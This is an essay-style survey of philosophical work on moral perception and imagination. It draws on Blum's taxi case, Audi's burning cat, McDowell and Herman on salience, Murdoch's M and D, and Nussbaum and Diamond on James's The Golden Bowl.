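# Imagination in Moral Perception: How Reframing and Considering Alternatives Change What People Notice

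## Why people miss what matters morally at first glance

Moral perception is the ability to notice what matters morally in a particular situation. It comes before the parts of morality that philosophers have mostly written about, since nobody applies a rule about helping people in distress without first noticing that someone is in distress. Moral imagination is the use of imagination to understand a situation morally or to find ways of acting in it. The two seem to be connected, because people often notice what they had missed only after they describe the situation differently, picture it from someone else's position, or ask what could have gone differently. Philosophers disagree about what the connection is, and psychologists have tested some of the disputed claims.

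The philosopher Lawrence Blum described a case of this kind in a 1991 essay in the journal *Ethics* that became a chapter of his book *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994). Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi, and so are a Black woman and her daughter. A cab stops for Tim, and he is relieved. He realises only later that the cab drove past the woman and her daughter before it reached him.

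The woman, the girl and the path of the cab were all in Tim's view, but he may have been too relieved at getting a ride to notice the people further up the pavement. Or he may have noticed that the cab passed two people and treated it as trivial. In that case he didn't grasp why it mattered: a driver may have refused a woman a ride because of her colour, in front of her child, and Tim gained by it.

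Hutchinson (1999) describes a real case in *Taxi Fleet Is Blind to African Americans*, a newspaper column. On a cold December evening in Manhattan, he, his wife and another African American couple watched one empty cab after another go by. One driver glanced at them, waved them off and stopped a few feet further on for a white couple. The white couple was in Tim's position and may have noticed only that a cab had come.

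Blum has a second case, which Jennifer Lyn Wright retells in an essay for Wisnewski's *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (2007). John and Joan sit next to each other on a fairly full subway train. A woman stands nearby with two full bags of groceries that are getting too heavy for her. John is aware of the woman in a general way but does not notice her distress. Joan does, and in Blum's words this "already provides her with a reason for action." John will probably stay in his seat because he has not noticed the distress, though he may hold exactly the same views as Joan about giving up seats.

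John could have repaired his lapse by looking up, because everything he missed was visible in the woman's face and arms. Tim's lapse is harder to repair. Looking longer at the woman would have shown him only that she was still waiting. To notice what he missed, he needed to compare what the driver did for him with what the driver did not do for her.

Blum concludes from cases like these that good principles and skill in deliberation may be of no use to a person who does not see that a situation is a moral one. In the 1991 version he adds that they "may even lead her astray". One can imagine Tim, for instance, spending the ride conscientiously working out a fair tip for the driver. Blum also considers the difference between people who see morally relevant features and people who miss them one of the most important moral differences. Two invented cases are not enough to support that claim.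 They show that a decent person can fail in this way, but psychological research is needed to find out how often people do and what helps them.

### Relevance and salience

A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that counts for or against some way of acting or judging. Such a feature is morally salient to an observer when it stands out to them. The woman's distress was equally relevant to what John and Joan should each do, but it was salient only to Joan.

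Much larger problems, too, are often morally relevant without being salient. A famine in a distant country is a strong reason to give money, yet most people don't think about it on most days. A detail can also be salient without being morally relevant. Suppose the woman on the train is wearing a bright yellow raincoat. The coat may be the one thing about her that John remembers, yet it gives him no reason to do anything. It is salient in the ordinary sense that it catches his eye, but it has no moral salience because it has no moral relevance.

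The distinction also affects blame. In *Virtue and Salience*, Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016) argue that ignoring a need that stands out to you shows a greater lack of benevolence, and deserves more blame, than ignoring one that does not. They use this to explain why failing to help a child who is drowning in front of you seems in some sense worse than failing to give to famine relief. By the same reasoning, a passenger who saw the woman's distress and kept his seat would deserve more blame than John. John is still not entirely cleared, because if Blum is right, the fact that her distress did not stand out to him already reflects badly on him.

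### Two senses of "moral perception"

Blum writes of perceiving and seeing throughout, but as far as Wright can tell, he never explains how literally he means these words. Philosophers use "moral perception" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a person perceives morally when she notices the features of a situation that matter morally. Joan does this when she notices distress on the train, although distress is a psychological fact that a pickpocket looking for a distracted victim could notice just as well. In the narrow sense, a person perceives morally when she experiences something as wrong, cruel or kind, so that the wrongness, cruelty or kindness is part of what she sees or hears.

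Most recent work concerns the narrow sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* adds to this the claim that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference, much as seeing a cat on a mat justifies the belief that the cat is there.

It is easy to confuse the broad sense of perception with the narrow one. Bergqvist and Cowan, in *Evaluative Perception*, avoid this by distinguishing three things, which the taxi case illustrates. Suppose the driver really did refuse the woman because of her colour. First, Tim at the kerb saw an event that was in fact unjust, though he experienced it only as the arrival of a cab. Second, he later judges from what he saw that it was unjust. Only the third is perception in the narrow sense, and it would have required the cab's going past to strike him as unjust while he watched, in the way that a tone of voice can sound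 demeaning as one hears it.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such experiences. One objection is that wrongness has no particular look, as redness and roundness do. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher McBrayer's reply that many non-moral properties don't look the same to everybody either. The taxi case still poses a problem for the narrow sense, because the cab's path would have looked the same if the driver had failed to see the woman, and then there would have been no discrimination to perceive. This does not refute the narrow view, since people can see apples even though a wax apple looks like a real one. But Tim cannot tell by eyesight alone whether the driver discriminated against the woman or failed to see her.

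Wright defends the literal reading with a different example, in which Joan watches some boys kicking an old dog that cannot defend itself. Joan disapproves because she sees that their actions are cruel, so the seeing cannot be the same as the disapproval. An opponent will say that Joan sees only the kicks and the helpless dog, and that her impression of cruelty comes from a feeling. Wright answers that those facts alone do not explain the feeling, because in some circumstances seeing someone kick an old dog would not arouse it. Something more is needed to explain the feeling, but it could be a quick judgement that the kicking is cruel, which Wright's example does not rule out. Wright also uses as evidence the fact that "Joan sees that their actions are cruel" is good English. Bergqvist and Cowan think such evidence is weak, since people talk in the same way when they merely judge on the basis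 of what they see.

The broad sense is therefore the safer starting point. Everyone can agree that Joan noticed something John did not, whether or not moral properties ever appear in visual experience. *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) makes a similar recommendation to philosophers who explain virtue as sensitivity to what matters morally. It distinguishes two ideas of moral perception, one based on attention and the other on the content of experience, and argues that the first has strong empirical support and can explain everything these philosophers need it to explain.

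Silvia Panizza's *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* points out that the word "moral" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the mind that perceives or the reality it perceives. In Panizza's reading, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch treats the two as inseparable and uses "attention" to mean a patient, just and loving look at an individual.

### What imagination can do for Tim

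By the time Tim reconsiders what happened at the kerb, the moment is over. He can no longer look more closely, so he has to use memory and imagination to understand it better.

Tim can redescribe what happened, changing "I was lucky" to "the driver passed her over." The facts stay the same, but the second description includes the woman and the driver's choice, which the first left out. This is an example of reframing, which means redescribing or reorganising the same facts so that different features stand out. Reframing is related to what psychologists call framing effects, where a change of wording moves people's judgements although the relevant facts are the same. So the fact that Tim now feels differently about his ride doesn't prove that he understands it better.

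Tim can also try perspective-taking, which means imagining a situation as another person experiences it. He imagines the daughter watching her mother raise a hand for a cab, which passes them and stops for a man a little further on. This adds details that the new description left out. A child was watching, and she may have seen this happen before and may be drawing conclusions about how much her mother counts. But Tim made up the raised hand and the earlier occasions, and the real girl may have been looking elsewhere.

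Tim can also vary the facts by asking whether the cab would have stopped for the woman if she had been white. This counterfactual alternative, a way things could have gone but didn't, bears directly on whether her colour had anything to do with it, which neither the new description nor the girl's viewpoint can settle. But Tim can't run the experiment, so he answers from what he already believes about cab drivers, and his answer is only as good as those beliefs. A man who had never heard of an evening like Hutchinson's might sincerely reply that of course the cab would have passed a white woman too.

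Tim can also imagine acting differently himself. If he had offered the woman the cab, she and her daughter would have been on their way and he would have waited a little longer. When he thinks of this, he stops judging the driver and sees that he had a choice himself, which he had been too relieved to notice.

These exercises depend on one another. People have to notice something before they can imagine it differently. Tim, for example, is unlikely to ask whether the cab would have stopped for a white woman unless he has already recalled that it did not stop for this woman. But he may have recalled that only because he had begun to include her in the story.

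### When the second reading is wrong

Tim's second reading could be mistaken. The driver may not have seen the woman, perhaps because a parked van blocked his view, in which case he did not choose to pass her over. Hutchinson had better evidence because the driver that evening looked at the two couples and waved them off before stopping for somebody else, whereas Tim did not see his driver look at the woman or wave her off.

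If Tim is wrong about the driver's motive, he would have to give up the accusation and any indignation based on it, but the rest of the second reading would still hold. The woman and her daughter were waiting, the cab left them waiting, and Tim could have offered it to them.

It is not obvious what happens to a person's perception when new information corrects it in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who watches a father hug his child. The hug looks good, but the observer knows that the father has a criminal record of incest. The hug may still look good, while the knowledge cancels the observer's reason for believing that it is. Or the knowledge may change the experience itself, so that the hug looks bad. The encyclopedia does not settle which is right. The question matters for Tim because, if knowledge can change how a hug looks, imagining an alternative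 might change how a passing cab looks.

Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, holds that moral perception means exploring particular people and situations with the help of imagination, and that the usual account of it as registering properties such as wrongness leaves too much out. Ratajczyk admits that imagination can also go badly wrong, as it did when a newspaper columnist wrote about migrants as cockroaches.

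Other philosophers give imagination a smaller role. Some of those whom Bergqvist and Cowan survey suggest that experiences of value combine sensory, emotional and imaginative parts, and that the sensory part need not contain anything moral. The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Hutton and Wodak based on novels and thought experiments. They argue that a reader can come to a justified belief that slavery is wrong from a book, so at least some moral understanding comes through imagination without any perception of the thing judged. That would fit a view on which imagination prepares people to see, or helps them process what they have seen, but is not itself a way of seeing.

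Tim's case fits any of these accounts. When he comes to see the cab as having passed the woman over, his imagination may be part of the seeing, or it may have helped before or after it. It may also have misled him.

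## The view that moral perception is trained recognition

Many philosophers think that a well-trained person recognises what matters morally in much the same way that a lifeguard recognises drowning. The lifeguard can tell that a swimmer is in trouble when holidaymakers on the same beach see only a man bobbing upright in the water. She may have used her imagination while learning the job, and may use it again when a swimmer puzzles her, but she usually just looks. On this view, imagination at most helps people train their moral recognition or reconsider a first impression.

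Joan, the passenger who notices the woman with the heavy bags, seems to fit this view. She doesn't have to picture herself carrying the bags or ask what will happen if nobody stands up. According to Jacobs (2023), such a person must have acquired a trained sensibility, with settled patterns of desire and motivation, and the fluency in ethical concepts that lets her pick out the salient features of a situation. John presumably knows the word "distress" as well as Joan does, but he has had less practice in applying it to strangers on trains.

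Defenders of the view can also ask what determines which alternatives a person imagines. Tim could have imagined the cab in a different colour, or the woman with an umbrella. Something led him to imagine her with a different skin colour instead, and if that was recognition, then recognition can hardly come from imagination. This argument isn't conclusive, since a person might try out alternatives more or less at random and happen on a telling one. But it is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks imagination plays the larger part.

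### Audi and the burning cat

The usual test case comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977). Jim comes round a corner, sees some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and at once thinks that what they are doing is wrong. As *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* (McGrath, 2025) points out, Harman accepted that someone like Jim literally perceives the wrongness, so long as he already has a moral outlook. Harman's doubt was about evidence, since he thought that scientists can test their principles against observations of non-moral events but moralists cannot.

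Audi (2015) goes further in *Moral Perception Defended*, holding that people like Jim perceive wrongs in the narrow sense of moral perception and can thereby know that someone is acting wrongly. His account starts from ordinary seeing. Jim sees some boys burning a cat by seeing colours, shapes and movements, which he doesn't see by seeing anything else. Audi compares this with action, where a man greets a friend by raising his hand but doesn't raise his hand by doing anything else.

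The moral part of the account rests on the idea that a wrong act is always wrong because of its other features, such as being a lie or a stabbing, or putting an animal through agony for fun. Jim sees the features that make the burning wrong, and by seeing them in the right way he sees its wrongness. Audi calls wrongness perceptible but not perceptual, because we can see it only through other things that we see in the way we see the orange of the flames.

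A dog could watch the same fire without perceiving a wrong, so the account depends on what "in the right way" means. Part of it is background understanding. Someone who sees a man slashing a car's tyres sees a wrong only if she knows that the car belongs to somebody else and has some grasp of why destroying other people's property matters. The rest is a felt sense of wrongness, which Audi says must be integrated with the seeing and not just added to it. If Jim's lunch had made him feel sick while he watched the fire, the feeling would have nothing to do with the cat. In moral perception, his sense of wrongness is a response to the burning, and he feels the connection between them. Normally he is then disposed to believe that the act is wrong *because* the boys are tormenting an animal.

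This sense can be an emotion such as revulsion, but Audi thinks it may also be a cooler impression that something doesn't fit. It doesn't require words or even a belief. A small child may be disturbed to see a feverish boy get medicine and a feverish girl get none, before having any concept of injustice. When Audi recognises his friend Rosaria in an airport, her colours and shape cause the recognition. The visible features of the burning play the same causal role in Jim's case, so wrongness itself doesn't have to act on the eye.

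Imagination plays little part in any of this. Audi mentions it as a comparison, because perception and imagination can both let someone grasp at once what reasoning would reach only in many steps.

Some critics suspect that Jim quickly infers the wrongness from a principle about cruelty instead of seeing it. Antti Kauppinen, reviewing Audi's book *Moral Perception* (2013), also questions whether Jim could see the wrongness by seeing the flames. One can see that a woman is angry by seeing her furrowed brow, because the brow shows her anger, and one can see a home run by seeing the ball go over the stands, because that is part of what a home run is. The flames are not related to the wrongness in either way, unless moral facts are just natural facts, which Audi does not assume. A reliable link between the two would not be enough, since seeing a ship's wake is not seeing the ship.

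Audi answers that we see anger through its effects and wrongs through their grounds, and that grounds are no worse a guide than effects because they guarantee the wrongness. This is a good argument about what we can know, but a weaker one about what we can see. A man who watches someone swallow a certainly fatal poison knows that she will die, but he hasn't seen her death. Audi can reply that the wrongness of the burning doesn't come later, as the death does, because the tormenting is part of what the wrong consists in. The dispute therefore depends on how closely wrongness is tied to the features that make an act wrong, and observing the act more closely can't settle that.

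Daniel Crow thinks accounts of this kind are implicitly committed to moral knowledge that does not come from experience, even though the appeal to perception seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Audi admits that his wider theory is rationalist. He denies only that Jim has to grasp the general link between torment and wrongness to respond to it.

### What McDowell's virtuous person sees

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell asks what a kind person knows. He starts from the observation that a kind person behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, and because it calls for it, so she must be able to tell when it does. McDowell describes this ability as a sort of perceptual capacity. It is moral perception in the broad sense, which need not include any visual experience of kindness or wrongness.

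A soft-hearted examiner who raises a student's mark because the student is crying has noticed the tears but missed the other candidates' right to fair marking. McDowell argues from conflicts like this that nobody can be fully kind without the sensitivity that makes people fair, and he extends the argument to all the virtues. On his view, a moral upbringing should produce one complex sensitivity to whatever a situation requires.

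McDowell's example of salience is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. This person could dwell on how fun the party will be, or on the fact that the friend is unhappy and open to being comforted. Someone with the right conception of how to live sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact, and it moves them to act.

McDowell denies that virtue works by weighing, so on his view she has not weighed the friend against the party and found that the friend counts for more. He uses danger to explain why. A courageous person who has to stand her ground knows that she may be killed, and she cares about staying alive, but in this situation she does not see the danger as any reason to leave. The requirement to stay has silenced it. If she were weighing the danger against the reasons for staying, she might also feel pulled to run in proportion to the weight she gave it,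 and then McDowell could not distinguish her from someone who badly wants to run and controls himself. He follows Aristotle in treating the self-controlled person as less than virtuous. That person's desire to run clouds his appreciation of what he sees, so he doesn't fully share the courageous person's view of the situation.

*Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* discusses virtue ethicists who find this picture too demanding to be plausible as an account of human virtue, but who still hope to distinguish virtue from self-control by the absence of conflicting motives. The article argues that they can't do both. If a virtuous person can lose something by doing the right thing, and be right to feel bad about losing it, there is no principled reason why she should not also feel torn. *Virtuous Construal* defends McDowell by arguing that silencing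 happens in fewer cases than people usually suppose, so a virtuous person need not be detached or unfeeling. The idea of trained recognition doesn't depend on who is right, because someone could reliably see that her friend's trouble is what matters tonight and still be sorry about the party.

The view depends more on McDowell's claim that nobody can write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. He says that however carefully someone drew up a code, applying it mechanically would strike them as wrong in some cases, even though they had not changed their mind. He uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the worry that, without a rule, nothing makes a person's judgements consistent. A pupil has been adding two each time, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, and thinks he is going on as before. Nothing he wrote or said up to 1000 ruled this out, because any run of correct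 answers is compatible with a later mistake. People continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as similar. McDowell concludes that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly.

He adds that children learn what kindness requires from a few examples and some talk about them, and then cope with new cases. That is remarkable, but it would be even more remarkable if each child had worked out from those examples a universal formula that no adult can state.

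McDowell makes a good case that rules alone aren't enough for moral perception, but people might still rely on them to know where to look.

### Rules that say where to look

Kant's test for an action starts from a maxim, which is roughly a person's own account of what he proposes to do and why. The person then asks whether he could will that everybody act on it. The test is of little use to someone who leaves the morally relevant features out of his maxim. For example, "I'll take the cab that has stopped for me, so as to get home" passes easily, even if it omits something morally relevant about the situation.

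Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, took up this problem in her 1985 essay *The Practice of Moral Judgment*. She argued that people bring to Kant's test a kind of moral knowledge they acquired growing up, which she called knowledge of "rules of moral salience". These rules help people notice what needs moral thought, but don't tell them what to do. A child who has learned that lies need care notices when she is about to tell one and knows to think first, though she has not yet learned when a lie is permissible. The title of Herman's later lectures, *Moral Literacy* (1997), suggests a comparison with reading, which fluent readers do without spelling out the letters they once had to learn.

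Herman therefore separates noticing from judging. McDowell thinks that seeing the friend's trouble as salient already settles what to do, but Herman thinks it shows that a judgment is needed, which the person then makes according to a principle.

Her account also explains better how a moral education can be mistaken. A child in a segregated town might learn to notice when a shopkeeper keeps a white customer waiting, but not when he does it to a Black customer. On Herman's view, the child's rules of salience are mistaken and not just unfamiliar, because such rules exist to put into practice the respect that everyone owes to persons as beings who can reason and choose. A rule that leaves some persons out fails by that standard, and people can correct it by asking who is affected and how others can harm or disregard them.

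McDowell has more trouble with the segregated town. He thinks that people judge consistently because they share ways of responding, and that philosophers cannot inspect these from outside. If all the white townspeople share a blind spot, they will agree that they see perfectly well. McDowell can say that they are wrong, but he gives them less help in finding this out than Herman, who gives them a standard. Even with that standard, a man whose upbringing keeps him from noticing the Black customer is unlikely to realize unprompted that his rules need correcting. Somebody may have to complain, or he may have to imagine standing in that shop himself.

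### Wrong acts that look nothing alike

Lifeguards can learn to spot drowning because drowning people tend to look alike, with the head low in the water and the mouth at the surface. Wrong acts don't share a look. Burning a cat looks nothing like forging a signature, which looks much like signing one's own name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Huemer and Indrek Reiland with the objection that wrongness has no look. They conclude that perception never justifies a moral belief.

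Audi thinks this asks for the wrong kind of experience. Nobody expects hearing a lie to be like looking at a picture, so he sees no reason to expect it of a sense of injustice. He also notes that one sees a cliff's danger by seeing the steep slope or the slippery-looking rock. His example can be extended to other dangers. A cliff, a frayed cable and a patch of black ice have no look in common, yet people learn to see that each is dangerous. They could learn to recognise wrongs in the same way, one kind at a time. They would still miss a forgery that leaves no visible trace, and Audi allows that some wrongs, such as plagiarism, may not be perceptible.

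That answer is fair, but an opponent will say that people only judge the ice to be dangerous. The objection is much weaker against moral perception in the broad sense, because Joan has to recognise distress, which often does have a distinctive look.

Training might instead improve attention, without enabling people to see wrongness itself. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner propose roughly this in *Attentional Moral Perception*, where they hold that people's attention tends to go to the morally relevant features they perceive. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts much of their account, including that attention explains why Joan notices what John misses and why she would be less likely to be mistaken about it. In a standard kind of experiment, arrows on a screen direct people's attention towards or away from the place where a target is about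 to appear, and people report the target's features more accurately when the arrow has pointed to the right place. Because attention is selective, it also helps people to pick out part of a scene as a situation that calls for moral judgement.

But Hutton argues that attention to the facts can't by itself give anyone moral knowledge. The facts that make an act wrong are usually non-moral, and except in trivial cases, no one can validly infer from such facts alone that something is wrong. Harman's hoodlums, for example, may be attending very closely to the cat's agony, since they set out to cause it, and still not see that what they are doing is wrong.

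Hutton's other argument concerns people whose moral beliefs change because of something they witness. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that progress could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, saw the heads fall into a box, and became certain that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads. If he had merely paid attention to the details, he should have kept applying his old theory to them. Hutton concludes that something with moral content must have moved him, and thinks emotion is the best candidate. He also thinks emotions explain why people attend to morally relevant features. McGrath comes close to this view when she describes moral experience as perception "with an affective assist", and Kauppinen remarks that what Audi calls a sense of wrongdoing sounds a lot like a feeling.

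Emotion helps explain how people recognize wrongs that look nothing alike, since they can feel indignant about both a burned cat and a forged will. But emotion is less trustworthy than Hutton's example suggests. Someone watching surgery for the first time may feel horror at the blood, though the surgeon is doing nothing wrong. So emotions need training as well. Tolstoy's case complicates this, because part of his education had taught him that executions could be right. Perhaps an older lesson, that killing is horrible, affected him more strongly than the newer one. If so, a person's training can produce conflicting responses, and he can't decide which to trust just by knowing that both come from training.

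### Cases where nobody just sees the answer

The cat is an easy case, but Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object that in complex cases nobody "just sees" what to do. For example, a woman promised her father never to put him in a home. He now has dementia and wanders out at night, and her teenage children are exhausted from watching him. She may think about what to do for months, and saying that she perceived the answer seems to leave out most of how she reached it.

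McDowell anticipates this, saying that it may take effort to see a case in the right light, and that a person who doesn't see it at once can still be persuaded by argument. A friend who asks the woman "Don't you see?" can often go on to describe the situation differently, or remind her what promises are for. McDowell counts such arguments as appeals to reason, even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does.

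This keeps the idea that recognition comes at the end, but it makes recognition much less direct. The friend who offers a new description is reframing the facts, and the woman may have to imagine her father's first week in the home before she can tell whether the description is right. McDowell can call reframing and imagining aids to perception, but in hard cases people seem to rely mostly on these aids to recognize what matters. Ratajczyk takes both this objection and the one about looks as reasons to make imagination part of perception itself.

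This case is less of a problem for Herman, who never said that noticing would settle the matter. The woman has learned from her upbringing that her promise, her father's safety and her children's exhaustion all matter, but she still has to judge what to do. Hard cases require this modest kind of recognition as much as easy ones do, because she can't deliberate about a promise she has forgotten or a child whose tiredness she hasn't noticed.

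### Where Tim's training failed

Audi describes a lapse much like Tim's. Before a meeting, a domineering man shakes hands with a smaller man of lower status and squeezes so hard that the other's hand turns red. An onlooker sees the squeeze and the redness, but it seems to her only later that she has witnessed an intimidation. She could have seen it at the time if she had been more alert.

On the view that moral perception is trained recognition, Tim too could have done better at the kerb. A better-trained man would have noticed that the cab had left a woman and a child standing, and would have wondered why before he reached for the door. Herman might say that Tim had never learned to treat being passed over as something to think about, or had never learned to apply the lesson to cabs. McDowell might say that relief clouded his view. Either way, his training was inadequate, and he used imagination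 to correct the failure afterwards, which was slower and risked being unfair to the driver. If the correction lasts, he will need less imagination next time and will look along the pavement before he gets into a cab.

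## Murdoch's view: seeing a person justly takes imagination

If moral perception is trained recognition, people mostly need imagination when recognition has failed, as Tim does when he thinks again about the cab. Iris Murdoch gives imagination a much larger role. She thinks that people see one another through images they have already formed, many of them self-serving, and that replacing these with truer ones is a large part of moral life. Her main example is a family matter in which nobody is visibly helped or harmed.

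### M and D

Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection", in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), includes the example of a woman, M, who feels that her son has married beneath him. M grants that her daughter-in-law, D, is good-hearted, but finds her unpolished, undignified, too familiar, brusque, sometimes plainly rude and always "tiresomely juvenile". She also dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is a very correct person, so she lets none of this show and behaves beautifully to D throughout.

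M could hold on to her grievance and keep thinking that her poor son has married a silly, vulgar girl. But she is intelligent and capable of self-criticism. She admits that she is old-fashioned, conventional and certainly jealous, and that she may be prejudiced, narrow-minded and snobbish. She decides to look again. As she observes D, or at least thinks about her, her view gradually changes. She comes to find D "not vulgar but refreshingly simple, not undignified but spontaneous", gay rather than noisy, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

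Murdoch asks us to suppose that the young couple have emigrated, or that D has died. With D gone, M's new view can't be a response to D growing up, so the change must be in M. M also has no opportunity to act on her new view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, many moral philosophers of the 1950s assumed that a person's inner life mattered morally only when it led to choices and actions. On that assumption, nothing of moral interest has happened to M, who behaved well towards D before and can't behave differently towards her now, but Murdoch thinks M has been morally active the whole time.

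M's new words express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The influential Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that such a word combines a neutral description with an evaluation that the speaker adds. On his view, M could have kept her description of D and reversed the evaluation. Murdoch thinks M has no such neutral description to keep. Suppose D used to visit without telephoning first. When M thinks of D as vulgar, she groups these visits with D's accent and clothes, as signs of a poor upbringing. When she thinks of D as simple, she groups them with D's good heart, because D came when she felt like seeing the family. M would also now be surprised to learn that D had planned her visits to catch the house untidy, which would not have surprised her before. How M groups D's actions and what she expects of D have therefore changed along with her evaluation.

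Murdoch calls what M does attention, a word she took from the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil. Weil described the soul as emptying itself to receive the being it looks at. Attention in Murdoch's sense is more active, because M has to work against her own jealousy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways to fail at it. A person may not notice that anyone needs her attention, like John on the train. She may try to attend to someone but keep returning to her own resentments. Or she may keep the other person in mind and still not see that person justly.

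Accuracy alone isn't enough either. In Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, Julius King notices other people's vanity and uses it to manipulate them. He would probably have observed D more sharply than M did. Murdoch says that M is trying to see D "justly or lovingly" as well as accurately. This raises the question of what love adds to accuracy, and whether it might add something untrue.

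### Imagination and fantasy

Murdoch defined imagination in "The Darkness of Practical Reason" (1966), a review of a book by the philosopher Stuart Hampshire. Stern (2022) explains in *How is human freedom compatible with the authority of the Good?* that Hampshire kept reason and will apart and treated imaginings as ideas that merely drift through the mind. Murdoch replied that people actively imagine, and do so most of the time. She described imagining as reflection on people and events that "builds detail, adds colour, conjures up possibilities" and goes beyond the strictly factual.

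In D's case, the strict facts might include that she called on a Tuesday without telephoning. Her hopes, and how M's politeness felt to her, go beyond those facts. But M's first picture of D went beyond the facts too, since nobody can simply observe that a son has married beneath him. M therefore had no purely factual view of D to return to. Murdoch thinks this is normal, and that people have already imagined a situation in a certain way by the time they sit down to be thoroughly rational about it.

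In the same essay, Murdoch says that justice and realism may require a person to suppress some pictures of other people and encourage different ones. She writes that "we have already partly willed our world when we come to look at it." This has puzzled her readers, because elsewhere she insists that people discover value rather than create it. Stern argues that the will helps people see reasons that already exist. D was already spontaneous, but M would not have noticed this without making an effort.

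This also gives Murdoch an answer to anyone who points out that Joan just sees the woman struggling with her bags. Stern considers the Good Samaritan, who sees an injured traveller and helps him without having to imagine anything at the time. Stern suggests that the Samaritan is drawing on an outlook he formed earlier by imagining and attending. That is possible, but we don't learn from the parable how he formed his outlook. He may have learned to help injured people by watching his mother do it.

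Murdoch notes in the 1966 essay that people who disapprove of this kind of imagining call it "fantasy" or "wishful thinking". In *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992), she distinguishes fantasy from imagination more sharply. She describes fantasy as egoistic and somewhat mechanical, producing "narrowly banal false pictures", while imagination explores the world freely and moves towards what is true and deep. M's first picture of D is fantasy in this sense, although M isn't daydreaming. It serves her jealousy by letting her look down on a rival as silly and vulgar.

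Gallego-Ortiz (2026), in *Iris Murdoch’s Concept of Imagination and Its Role in Moral Life*, connects fantasy with the prisoners in Plato's cave, who take shadows on a wall for reality and never ask what casts them. People can't do without images, so they can improve only by replacing worse images with better ones. Gallego-Ortiz therefore reads imagination as a capacity for interpretation. M begins with assumptions about what D's behaviour means, but treats that behaviour as possible evidence against them. Her revised picture lets her see more, which may lead her to revise it again.

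M can never finish this process, and her concepts may change along with her picture of D. Murdoch remarks that people have a different image of courage at forty than at twenty. M may similarly learn something about what spontaneity is by thinking about D.

On this reading, Murdoch also differs from McDowell, whom she influenced. McDowell's kind person perceives what a situation requires her to do, whereas M has nothing to do and is trying to understand a person. Gallego-Ortiz takes this contrast from Evgenia Mylonaki, another interpreter of Murdoch, and says McDowell's account remains tied to action while Murdoch's is contemplative. M's case suggests that moral perception can matter even when no action is called for. But most people who need to be seen justly are still in the life of the person judging them, and they may care more about how they are treated than about what that person privately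 thinks.

### Did M notice more?

Ratajczyk reports that the philosopher Christopher Cordner argues that M redescribes what she had already seen and is oriented to D differently, without discovering or looking for further details about her. How D appears to M now depends more on D and less on M's own preoccupations, which also leaves M more exposed to D. Cordner finds a different reading, that M simply noticed more about D, in the work of Bridget Clarke, Julia Driver and Elijah Millgram, and considers it a revealing mistake.

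Murdoch's text fits Cordner's reading better, since she pairs each of M's new words with an old one and mentions no new information. Learning that D liked chocolate or was afraid of snakes would not have made M fairer to her, and Julius King has plenty of details. But Murdoch says that imagination "builds detail". Ratajczyk answers that Murdoch means making the image of a person richer and truer, which doesn't require collecting more facts.

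The two readings are easier to combine than Cordner's criticism suggests. M's orientation would change first and the details would follow. Once she stops looking for proof that her son married badly, she may remember things that had not interested her before, such as D sitting up with him when he was ill. M also needs some such details, because if she recalled nothing that fitted the new picture of D better than the old one, she would have little reason to think the new one truer and not just nicer.

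### Nussbaum and Diamond on making new pictures

Murdoch says little about what goes on in M's mind as her view changes. Martha Nussbaum's 1985 essay discusses a fuller example from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Adam Verver is very close to his daughter Maggie, but they must part so she can live her own life with her husband. To accept this, he has to stop thinking of her as a child in his care. He pictures her as "a creature consciously floating and shining in a warm summer sea", afloat among dangers.

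Nussbaum calls Adam's sacrifice an act of imaginative interpretation, in which he sees Maggie as a free woman, not bound by his wishes. She thinks the exact image matters. If James had written only that Adam thought of his daughter as an autonomous being, the thought would have been correct but would have lacked the generosity and feeling that Nussbaum admires in Adam.

A reviewer of Ratajczyk's article worried that such examples present an ordinary capacity as a literary achievement, whereas Murdoch believed that an unreflective peasant or the mother of a large family could be virtuous. Ratajczyk replies that such people may also be imaginative in how they deal with their crops, animals and children. That seems fair, since a parent doesn't need James's literary skill to stop treating a grown daughter as a child.

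A more serious doubt is whether Adam's picture of Maggie, in which she could not sink except in play, is true. But by this point in the novel, Maggie has discovered that her husband and her father's wife have been lovers. James leaves it unclear how much Adam knows. Adam may have seen his daughter's strength, or he may have imagined her in the way that made it easiest to let her go.

Cora Diamond replied to Nussbaum in an essay in *The Realistic Spirit* (1991). She took up James's idea that any situation, even one without travel or danger, can become an adventure for someone who meets it with a livelier sense of life and of uncertainty. Diamond holds that the possibilities in a situation are not obvious, and that a person finds them only by responding creatively, in "a kind of transforming perception". She admits that a vivid imagination can lead people into deep trouble, but thinks that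 being inattentive and refusing adventure are more dangerous.

A redescription in Plato's *Crito* shows what such a change of perception might be like. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito has arranged an escape. Crito tells him that by staying he would abandon his children and do what his enemies want. Socrates then imagines the laws of Athens confronting him as he is about to run away. They remind him that he owes them his upbringing and education, and that he has stayed in Athens for seventy years although free to leave. On this description, escaping means breaking an agreement and injuring something like a parent.

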